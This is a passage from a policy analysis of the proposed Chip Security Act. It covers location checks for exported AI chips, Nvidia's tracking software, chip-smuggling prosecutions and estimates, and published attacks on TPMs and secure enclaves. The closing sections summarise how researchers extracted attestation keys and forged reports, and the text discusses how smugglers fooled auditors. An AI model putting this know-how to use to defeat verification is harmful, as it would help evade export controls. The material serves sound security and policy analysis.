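| Rule on reporting diversion | required within 180 days | required within one year | optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | mandatory if found appropriate | optional | optional |

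The change to the reporting rule may matter most. Under the March text, the final rule had to require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. That wording puts the burden of proof on the owner, which a ping-based system requires. The June draft keeps the wording but provides only that the rule "may include" this duty. Without it, a company that learned a thousand chips had stopped responding would not have to tell the government under this rule.

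The June draft also lets the Secretary decide whether to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because a later treaty could use it. If this information weren't recorded at the time of export, it would be hard to reconstruct later.

The June draft states that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it from working outside a permitted area. Supporters often say that the bill excludes both, but this wording is narrower than a ban, especially since another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The list of things the Secretary is not directed to require also includes location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the bill relies at first on software,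 firmware and people, and on whatever protection the chip's device key already has.

Stronger protection would come later, if at all. The first study of improvements is due after two years, and Commerce may then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill were signed in December 2026, the requirements could come as late as December 2030. The study must estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism "at-scale", which is useful because the main danger is an attack that works across a whole product line.

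Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### What an exporter could do and still comply

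The draft lets Commerce decide how much an exporter has to prove, so the rule could be lenient. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could, for example, demand pings in Malaysia but accept audits in Norway.

Suppose an American server maker sells 10,000 chips to a cloud firm in Johor, and Commerce accepts an annual audit on a date agreed in advance. The auditors count 10,000 chips in January 2028. If the firm ships them to China the next day, the exporter remains compliant and the chips can run there for almost a year before the next audit. The draft does not specify how often auditors must visit, how many chips they must examine or whether they must switch any of them on.

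Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, and points out that nuclear inspectors also make unannounced ones. The comparison is inexact because a nuclear inspector may be looking for something the host has hidden, while a chip auditor is usually checking for missing chips, but advance notice helps the host in both cases. A firm with a month's warning has time to bring in dummy servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. If auditors instead came at random, once a year on average, the chance of a visit in any given three months would be 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%, and the firm could not prepare for it.

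Company certification depends on the certifier's honesty and records. It is probably adequate for a large American cloud company that must answer to courts and shareholders and protect its export licences. But if a corrupt employee falsified the inventory, certification would not reveal it until someone else counted the chips.

Pings come closest to testing the chip itself, and they can show that a chip is outside China. But a Chinese company could rent that chip over the internet from a data centre in Johor, where its location would be legal. Faisal describes separate language in the defence package, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on this kind of remote access. None of the listed mechanisms is required to record what a chip computes or to find chips that the exporter never listed.

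The main requirement also doesn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners. It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a product, so an H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stays with its owner would not need a mechanism. The draft lets the Secretary verify the location of products that "have been" exported, which might include older chips, but it doesn't require owners to install anything that would make verification possible.

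Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said at the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June draft would allow such a system but would not guarantee one.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Customers chose whether to install it, and it sent readings to an online portal hosted by Nvidia. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that these readings could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

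The software uses communication delays and telemetry (data that servers report about themselves) to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a large deployment for such a system, but equals only 2.5% of the four million H100s in Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs. Telemetry is weaker evidence than communication delays because an owner who controls a server can alter its telemetry, unless the chip signs the report, but cannot make a distant chip reply sooner than physics allows.

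A voluntary tracking tool helps owners locate their own chips. They want accurate results, so they have no reason to interfere with the software. Export enforcers need to detect owners who lie about where their chips are, and smugglers will not use such a tool voluntarily.

A missing report is stronger evidence of smuggling if the tool is mandatory. Suppose there are 100,000 exported chips, 1,000 of which were smuggled into China, and that smugglers never install the software. If 30% of honest owners' chips run it voluntarily, 69,300 honest chips don't report, along with the 1,000 smuggled ones. A chip that doesn't report then has only a 1.4% chance of being smuggled, so investigators learn almost nothing from the missing report. If the tool is mandatory and 99% of honest owners' chips report, only 990 honest chips don't, and about half of all non-reporting chips are smuggled, which makes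 them worth investigating.

Nvidia moved partway towards this on 30 November 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia also plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to its servers worldwide. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that a new compliance chief will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) states that on-site inspections will accompany the software. The announcement came three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export compliance.

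Faisal describes the software as able to track processors for US government audits. The government might therefore see data that would otherwise go only to the customer and Nvidia, and could use it as evidence against the firm that installed the software. A dishonest customer would then have a reason to tamper with the software, a reason it would not have if the software were used only for maintenance.

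Nvidia's main sanction is the loss of official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify for that status. Losing it would hurt a firm that wants to buy chips next year, but not a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, and the requirement covers neoclouds rather than every foreign buyer. Nvidia could relax the requirement at any time, and has a commercial reason not to scrutinise good customers closely. The Chip Security Act would apply to other chip designers as well, and would make a breach a violation of export-control law.

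### The dispute over feasibility

The industry's objections began with the first version of the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reports that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association went further, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

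There are reasonable grounds for this. The H100 demonstration did not show how the method would perform at scale, with owners who want it to fail. The original bill allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June draft would require Commerce to address this problem in its regulations.

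The mechanism could also introduce a vulnerability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that American agencies and infrastructure operators use the same chips that Nvidia exports. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive American systems are, or disable them. Such a shutdown seemed more plausible under the original Senate bill, which directed officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of certain chips. The June draft does not list that study, and directs officials to examine whether each method would introduce vulnerabilities. Exempting chips inside the United States helps less than it appears to, because Nvidia might well ship the same firmware everywhere.

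Supporters reply that most of the technology is already in the chips. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is embedded in its processors. A firmware update would therefore avoid the long wait for a new architecture, and IAPS estimates that it could take as little as six months. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that delay-based checks can already achieve country-level precision, and that the bill lets companies choose their own process. Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since even the higher IAPS estimate, 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each, comes to $12.5 million a year.

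In November 2026 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had privately answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary. His recollection alone is modest evidence, because the representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the story, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill can work. It became more credible less than three weeks later, when Nvidia ordered a whole class of customers to run software that uses signal delay to check locations.

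The two sides are partly arguing about different things. It was fair to call ping-based enforcement untested in March 2026, and its detection rate in practice is still unknown. The objection that the June draft is infeasible is harder to defend, because the draft calls for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment and accepts an audit, which companies have long known how to do. The draft also contains much of the review that the industry requested in 2025, including public consultation and a cost analysis, although these would come after the bill passes, not before.

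Another objection is that tracking could cost American firms sales. Foreign buyers who dislike it might turn to Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, though its chips were still far behind in quality and scale when Transformer examined the argument. Tracking could also benefit some buyers. The House text of the bill, introduced in May 2025, suggests that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Gulf or Southeast Asian buyers who have trouble getting a licence may therefore accept tracking if it helps them get chips.

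Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. This would do more against smuggling than a location report, since a diverted chip might become useless. It would also come close to requiring a kill switch, which the current bill's sponsors have been careful to avoid.

### The H20 and buyers' trust

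On 31 July 2025, within three months of the bill's introduction, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market under the export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors, and should not have them. No public evidence has shown that the H20 contained either.

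Delay-based location checks need neither feature, as Transformer points out, and they do not expose the data a chip is processing. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, since Nvidia controls the firmware and the owner cannot fully inspect the hardware. A promise that the chip has no other functions today would not settle a suspicious buyer's worry that the update channel that makes location checks easy to introduce could later be used to add them.

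China's distrust may not matter much for export enforcement. The bill aims to keep restricted chips out of China, so the buyers subject to tracking are mostly in third countries, and many of them want Nvidia's chips enough to accept it. The distrust would matter more for mutual verification, because the Chinese government would have to rely on the results. If it would not trust Nvidia's assurances about a chip sold in China, it has even less reason to trust Nvidia-signed reports from chips in American data centres, which its engineers cannot inspect.

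## How controlled chips have reached China

Most of the smuggling that investigators have uncovered relied on companies that appeared to be ordinary customers. Chip designers often do not sell to the final user, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. A chip may first go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the route into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and sending the chips through a third country to their real destination (transshipment).

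Some Chinese companies have used controlled chips without moving them, by renting computing time in an approved country such as Malaysia. Until November 2026, US rules did not fully cover this.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three arranged for a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as their user. Company-1 allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025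 alone.

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too.

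The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in Company-1's storage sites to deceive Super Micro's auditors in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, but the Justice Department's account does not make clear whether the inspectors were deceived.

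Super Micro's compliance staff had already become suspicious. As Company-1's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

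A dummy server has no working chip to sign a challenge. If Company-1 had needed to prove its chips' locations every month, the servers diverted in April and May 2025 would have begun failing the check by June, two months before the audit and six months before the government inspection. Company-1 could have claimed that the machines were still in storage, but that would have become less plausible each month.

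An ownership registry would probably have helped less. Prosecutors describe Company-1's executives as participants, so a correct list of its owners might not have revealed anything unusual. A physical inspection could have exposed the scheme in August if auditors had switched on a random sample of servers or checked the building's power supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes, estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s. At 1,000 watts for a B200 and 700 watts for an H100 or H200, the chips alone would need about 68 megawatts, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply.

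### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers have also operated from inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

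The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. These charges were allegations when the department announced them in December 2025. Prosecutors say that conspirators bought chips through straw purchasers, who hide the real customer, and claimed that the goods were for American buyers or for countries where exports needed no licence. They also allege that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

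The Chip Security Act might not have applied to these chips, because its June 2026 draft exempts chips inside the United States. A seller who believes a buyer is American has no reason to prepare the chips for export, and a smuggler would not ask the seller to do so. A location check would therefore have detected the chips leaving the country only if it also covered domestic chips, or if Nvidia put the same mechanism in every chip and kept it running.

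A registry would have correctly listed Hsu as Hao Global's owner, which would not have been suspicious. The Chinese wire transfers were better evidence. An inspector at the port who opened a box and read the chip's identity from the chip itself could have ignored the false label, but would first have needed a reason to choose that box. In another prosecution, announced in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three defendants allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship to China through Thailand.

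### Small shipments in public records

C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for smaller flows in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three pathways that it traced:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers without credentials bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars.
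- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, had a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The 50 shipments averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight chips. The university purchases averaged about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the shipments and purchases together come to about 500 chips. Kondi expects the true volume to be much higher, because the records on universities cover only six months and C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

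If these chips had approved buyers and were required to report their location, a location check could have flagged them soon after they left those buyers. But each flag would have concerned only a server or two, and an agency with few investigators might not have followed it up. The university chips appeared in procurement records only once Chinese institutions were buying them, which was too late to stop the export. Inspectors might still be able to trace a chip to its seller if they could get its serial number.

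### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is much larger and less clear. Internal Megaspeed documents reviewed by Reuters record $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The documents do not show any of this hardware reaching China or identify who ultimately used the computing power. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has publicly found that it broke the export rules.

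In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its controls to block chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. According to New York Times reporting cited in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), three weeks later a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $33 million in assets. Sellers could still ship it chips without a licence because it was, on paper, a Singapore company.

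Much of the money came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One of Megaspeed's records shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The same person called such prepayments common, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

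One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023. McGuire points to a loophole in the export controls, which did not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres. Nvidia says it is completing its review of Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

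The main evidence of missing chips is that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors up to November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or 37%, might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

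A location check could have narrowed down where the chips were within weeks of each delivery. Chips that replied quickly to a landmark server in Malaysia would have been in or near Malaysia, regardless of who had counted them. The check could not have located chips in storage, because a chip without power cannot reply.

Company registry records could have alerted investigators earlier. They showed the ownership change in late 2023. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged IT equipment to Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, under an agreement dated 18 June 2024. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex 29 months later. The pledge is evidence of who financed the business, but not that anyone moved a chip. It would have been most useful to investigators for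 deciding which data centres to visit.

According to a timeline published by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and made an on-site check with Singapore police in June. According to AsiaOne, the check took place in Singapore, but Megaspeed also had subsidiaries and projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Officials in Singapore could interview the chief executive but could not count servers in another country.

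Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in December 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang brought the company under scrutiny. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to McGuire, Jensen Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025 and denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

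Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. In an earlier closed interview with House committees, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). McGuire wants investigators to work out with Nvidia and its customers how many chips went to which data centres. A mandatory record of each exported chip would have given investigators a starting point, but the June draft of the Chip Security Act leaves it optional.

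### Chips that stayed in Malaysia

In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives in their luggage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that each drive held 80 terabytes of training data, 4.8 petabytes in total. The engineers used rented servers with Nvidia chips to build AI models, which they planned to take back to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking the report.

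The hardware could have passed every check. The chips were in Malaysia, an inspector would have found them in their racks, and a registry could have listed the data centre's correct owner. Only records about the customer or the computation would have shown that the work was for a Chinese company. Even that discovery might not have led to a prosecution, because the export rules at the time generally permitted such rentals, with restrictions on particular users and purposes.

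Chinese companies may have gained access to more computing power by renting chips than through some of the smuggling. Apex's $4.2 billion in prepayments was larger than the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case, though the comparison is rough because one figure is for renting and the other for buying. A verifier that watched only for chips crossing the border would have missed the rented ones.

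### Estimates of the total

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's median for those years is close to that, at 466,000. The table below gives the published chip counts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The 2024 estimate from CNAS is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, and the 2025 one is by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

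| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The similar medians are weaker support than they appear. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

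Epoch also converts the chips into H100 equivalents, which count a more powerful chip as several H100s. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch combined an estimate of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale in China to get this figure.

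For the supply side, let *A* be the quantity of chips in known allegations, *r* the share that really reached China and *d* the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected. The total is then

*T* = *A* × *r* / *d*.

The allegations on Epoch's list total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. If half of those chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch's median assumption, the total smuggled is 564,000. If investigators detect 80%, the total falls to about 176,000, and if they detect 10%, it rises to 1.41 million. Epoch's full simulation gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

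The result also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in the list, or 89%. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the known total would shrink by more than a third.

The estimate from the Chinese market multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and reporters can contact them. For 2024, Epoch follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, both near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, sales come to 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Epoch's median estimate from the Chinese market, over the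 whole period, is about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

Proven cases set a minimum because any undetected smuggling would add to them. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg and says it matters greatly whether 50% or 90% is underwater. With 100,000 chips in proven cases, the total would be 200,000 if 50% were undetected and 1 million if 90% were. Allegations set a less certain minimum, since some may be false and officials may have intercepted some of the chips. Epoch still considers it almost certain that the true total is higher than the total in its list of allegations.

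Investigators can use trade statistics to identify suspicious routes. Tom's Hardware reported that computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so the increase alone is not evidence of smuggling. A more direct test would be to compare Malaysia's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Malaysia. Smuggling could make these records differ, because the exporter has a strong reason to disguise the chips, while the Chinese importer has little reason to do so if they are legal to sell in China. But ordinary differences in how countries classify goods and record their origin can also create such gaps.

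### Inspections, trackers and the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and end-use checks. In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. These methods catch smugglers, but cases take time. By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to the Department of Justice. In the Super Micro case, about ten months passed between the alleged $510 million diversion and the charges.

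US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Investigators need a warrant or the company's consent to do this. A tracker works even if the buyer is dishonest, and it can follow chips that are powered off and so cannot answer a ping. But it helps only with shipments that investigators already suspect, and it provides little information about what happens to the chips in the years after delivery.

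Foreign governments can monitor shipments that American officials cannot. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). But cooperation has been uneven. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had repeatedly asked for American help with its investigation into chip deals and had received only "limited" help.

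On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls (BIS, *News and Updates*). According to McGuire, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy. AsiaOne describes the rental restriction as a licence requirement for certain overseas data centres that supply significant computing capacity to Chinese firms.

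Under this rule, companies could not have shipped to Megaspeed in 2023 without a licence. An official could have asked why a firm with $33 million in assets was ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips, and who was paying. The licence requirement would have been less effective against Hsu, who lied about the goods and their recipients. Officials enforcing the limit on rentals will also depend on the data centre to know who its customers are, and a customer may be another shell company.

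A chip's location has also become harder to interpret, because since January 2026 the bureau has considered applications to export H200s to China case by case. If a ping placed an H200 in Shanghai, the verifier would have to look up whether that particular chip had a licence before treating its location as evidence of a crime.

### Deceit and the chip itself

The smuggling that prosecutors have described required only lies about customers and shipments. No one has publicly alleged that a smuggler in these cases extracted a device key, altered a chip's firmware or forged a signed reply. The closest equivalents were false labels and serial-number stickers, which were meant to deceive visual inspection.

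These cases are weak evidence about what smugglers could do. No law required the chips to report their locations, so smugglers did not have to defeat location reporting. Successful technical attacks might also be harder for investigators to discover than a warehouse full of dummies. In the Super Micro case, an alleged insider was senior enough to press for shipments to resume. That is a reason to send a chip's signed replies directly to the government instead of through the seller.

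Smugglers could also afford better methods. Epoch puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $30,000 chip could bring in an extra $15,000 to $30,000 before costs, and 80,000 chips could bring in an extra $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. A smuggling ring of that size could pay for a laboratory to defeat location checks.

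## Attacks on TPMs and secure enclaves

A smuggling ring or a state might be able to forge a chip's signed replies without an advanced laboratory. Academic researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, and sometimes with software alone. No published attack has extracted the device key of a data-centre AI chip such as the H100. But an H100 server also contains a main processor and often a TPM, and some proposed checks rely on their keys as well.

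### Trusted Platform Modules

A TPM is supposed to keep its keys secret even from someone who controls the rest of the computer. Some TPMs are separate chips, while others, called firmware TPMs, are programs that run on a small security processor inside the main processor.

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who specialised in breaking smart cards, showed that he could read secrets from a TPM made by the German company Infineon. He opened the chip in a laboratory and tapped its internal wiring, a method that took him months to work out. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible and that each one compromised only a single computer. No update can protect a chip from someone who opens it, but an attacker would have to repeat the work on every device, so the cost per chip *c* in the formula *F* + *cN* was high.

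ROCA, a flaw that researchers led from Masaryk University published in October 2017, was much more serious for anyone relying on a whole product line. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and the key is secure only if nobody can work them out. Infineon's software chose the primes from far too small a set, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, which owners give out freely, without physical access to the device. The researchers estimated the worst-case cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

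The flaw affected TPMs and smart cards sold over about five years, including models that had passed official security certification. Infineon fixed many TPMs with new firmware, but their owners then had to generate new keys. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. If an AI chip maker made a similar mistake with 2,048-bit keys, a state could forge the signatures of 1,000 chips for at most $40 million, without opening any of them.

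TPM-Fail, which Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published in November 2019, recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate chip made by STMicroelectronics. The attack worked because the time each TPM took to compute a signature depended slightly on secret numbers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the attack needed no physical access, yet compromised the key on which TPM attestation depends. The team recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes on a machine they controlled, and recovered a server's key over a fast network in five hours. Intel fixed its TPM with a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip.

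In 2023 a Berlin team extracted the full contents of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply, an attack they named faulTPM. They needed two to three hours of physical access to the computer and about $200 of equipment. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a similar technique against AMD's server processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that the earlier attack worked on three generations of chips and exposed the keys that sign their attestation reports. AMD cannot fully repair the weakness on finished chips because it affects start-up code built permanently into the silicon.

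A verifier that used a server's TPM to attest to an AI chip would therefore depend on the security of both the TPM and the chip. The TPM might still be worth including against a smuggler who relies only on forged papers, but it would add little against an owner willing to open the server.

### Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP

In 2015 Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which runs part of a program in a secure enclave. The processor signs reports about the program with an attestation key. In August 2018 an international team published Foreshadow, which extracted such a key using only software. Intel released updates and issued new keys. But SGX then signed reports anonymously on behalf of a large group, so a verifier could not tell which machine a stolen key had come from. The researchers warned that one compromised machine could undermine trust in all SGX machines.

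Plundervolt (2019) let an administrator corrupt an enclave's calculations by lowering the processor's voltage. SGAxe (2020) and ÆPIC Leak (2022) again exposed attestation keys, and Downfall (2023) leaked data that enclaves were processing. All of these attacks used software alone and affected whole families of processors, and Intel released updates against each. These updates help a verifier only if the verifier rejects reports from machines that haven't installed them. The verifier must also reject keys issued before the update, since a copied key still works after the original machine is updated.

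AMD designed Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) with this problem in mind. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Each processor contains a secret root seed *S*, which only its permanent start-up code is meant to read. In simplified form, firmware with security version *v*, numbered from 0 to 255, receives a secret that the processor makes by applying a hash function *H* to the seed 255 − *v* times:

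*s*(*v*) = *H*(*H*(… *H*(*S*) …)).

A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who extracts the secret for version 10 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 9, but cannot compute the secret for version 11. A flaw in old firmware should therefore not allow anyone to forge reports from newer firmware. However, someone who obtains *S* itself can calculate the secret for every version.

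Shen and Qin did this on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and could then use the seed to forge a valid report for any firmware version. They used only software, but needed full control of the server, including the ability to install old firmware. The server's owner already has that control, though an intruder might find it difficult to get.

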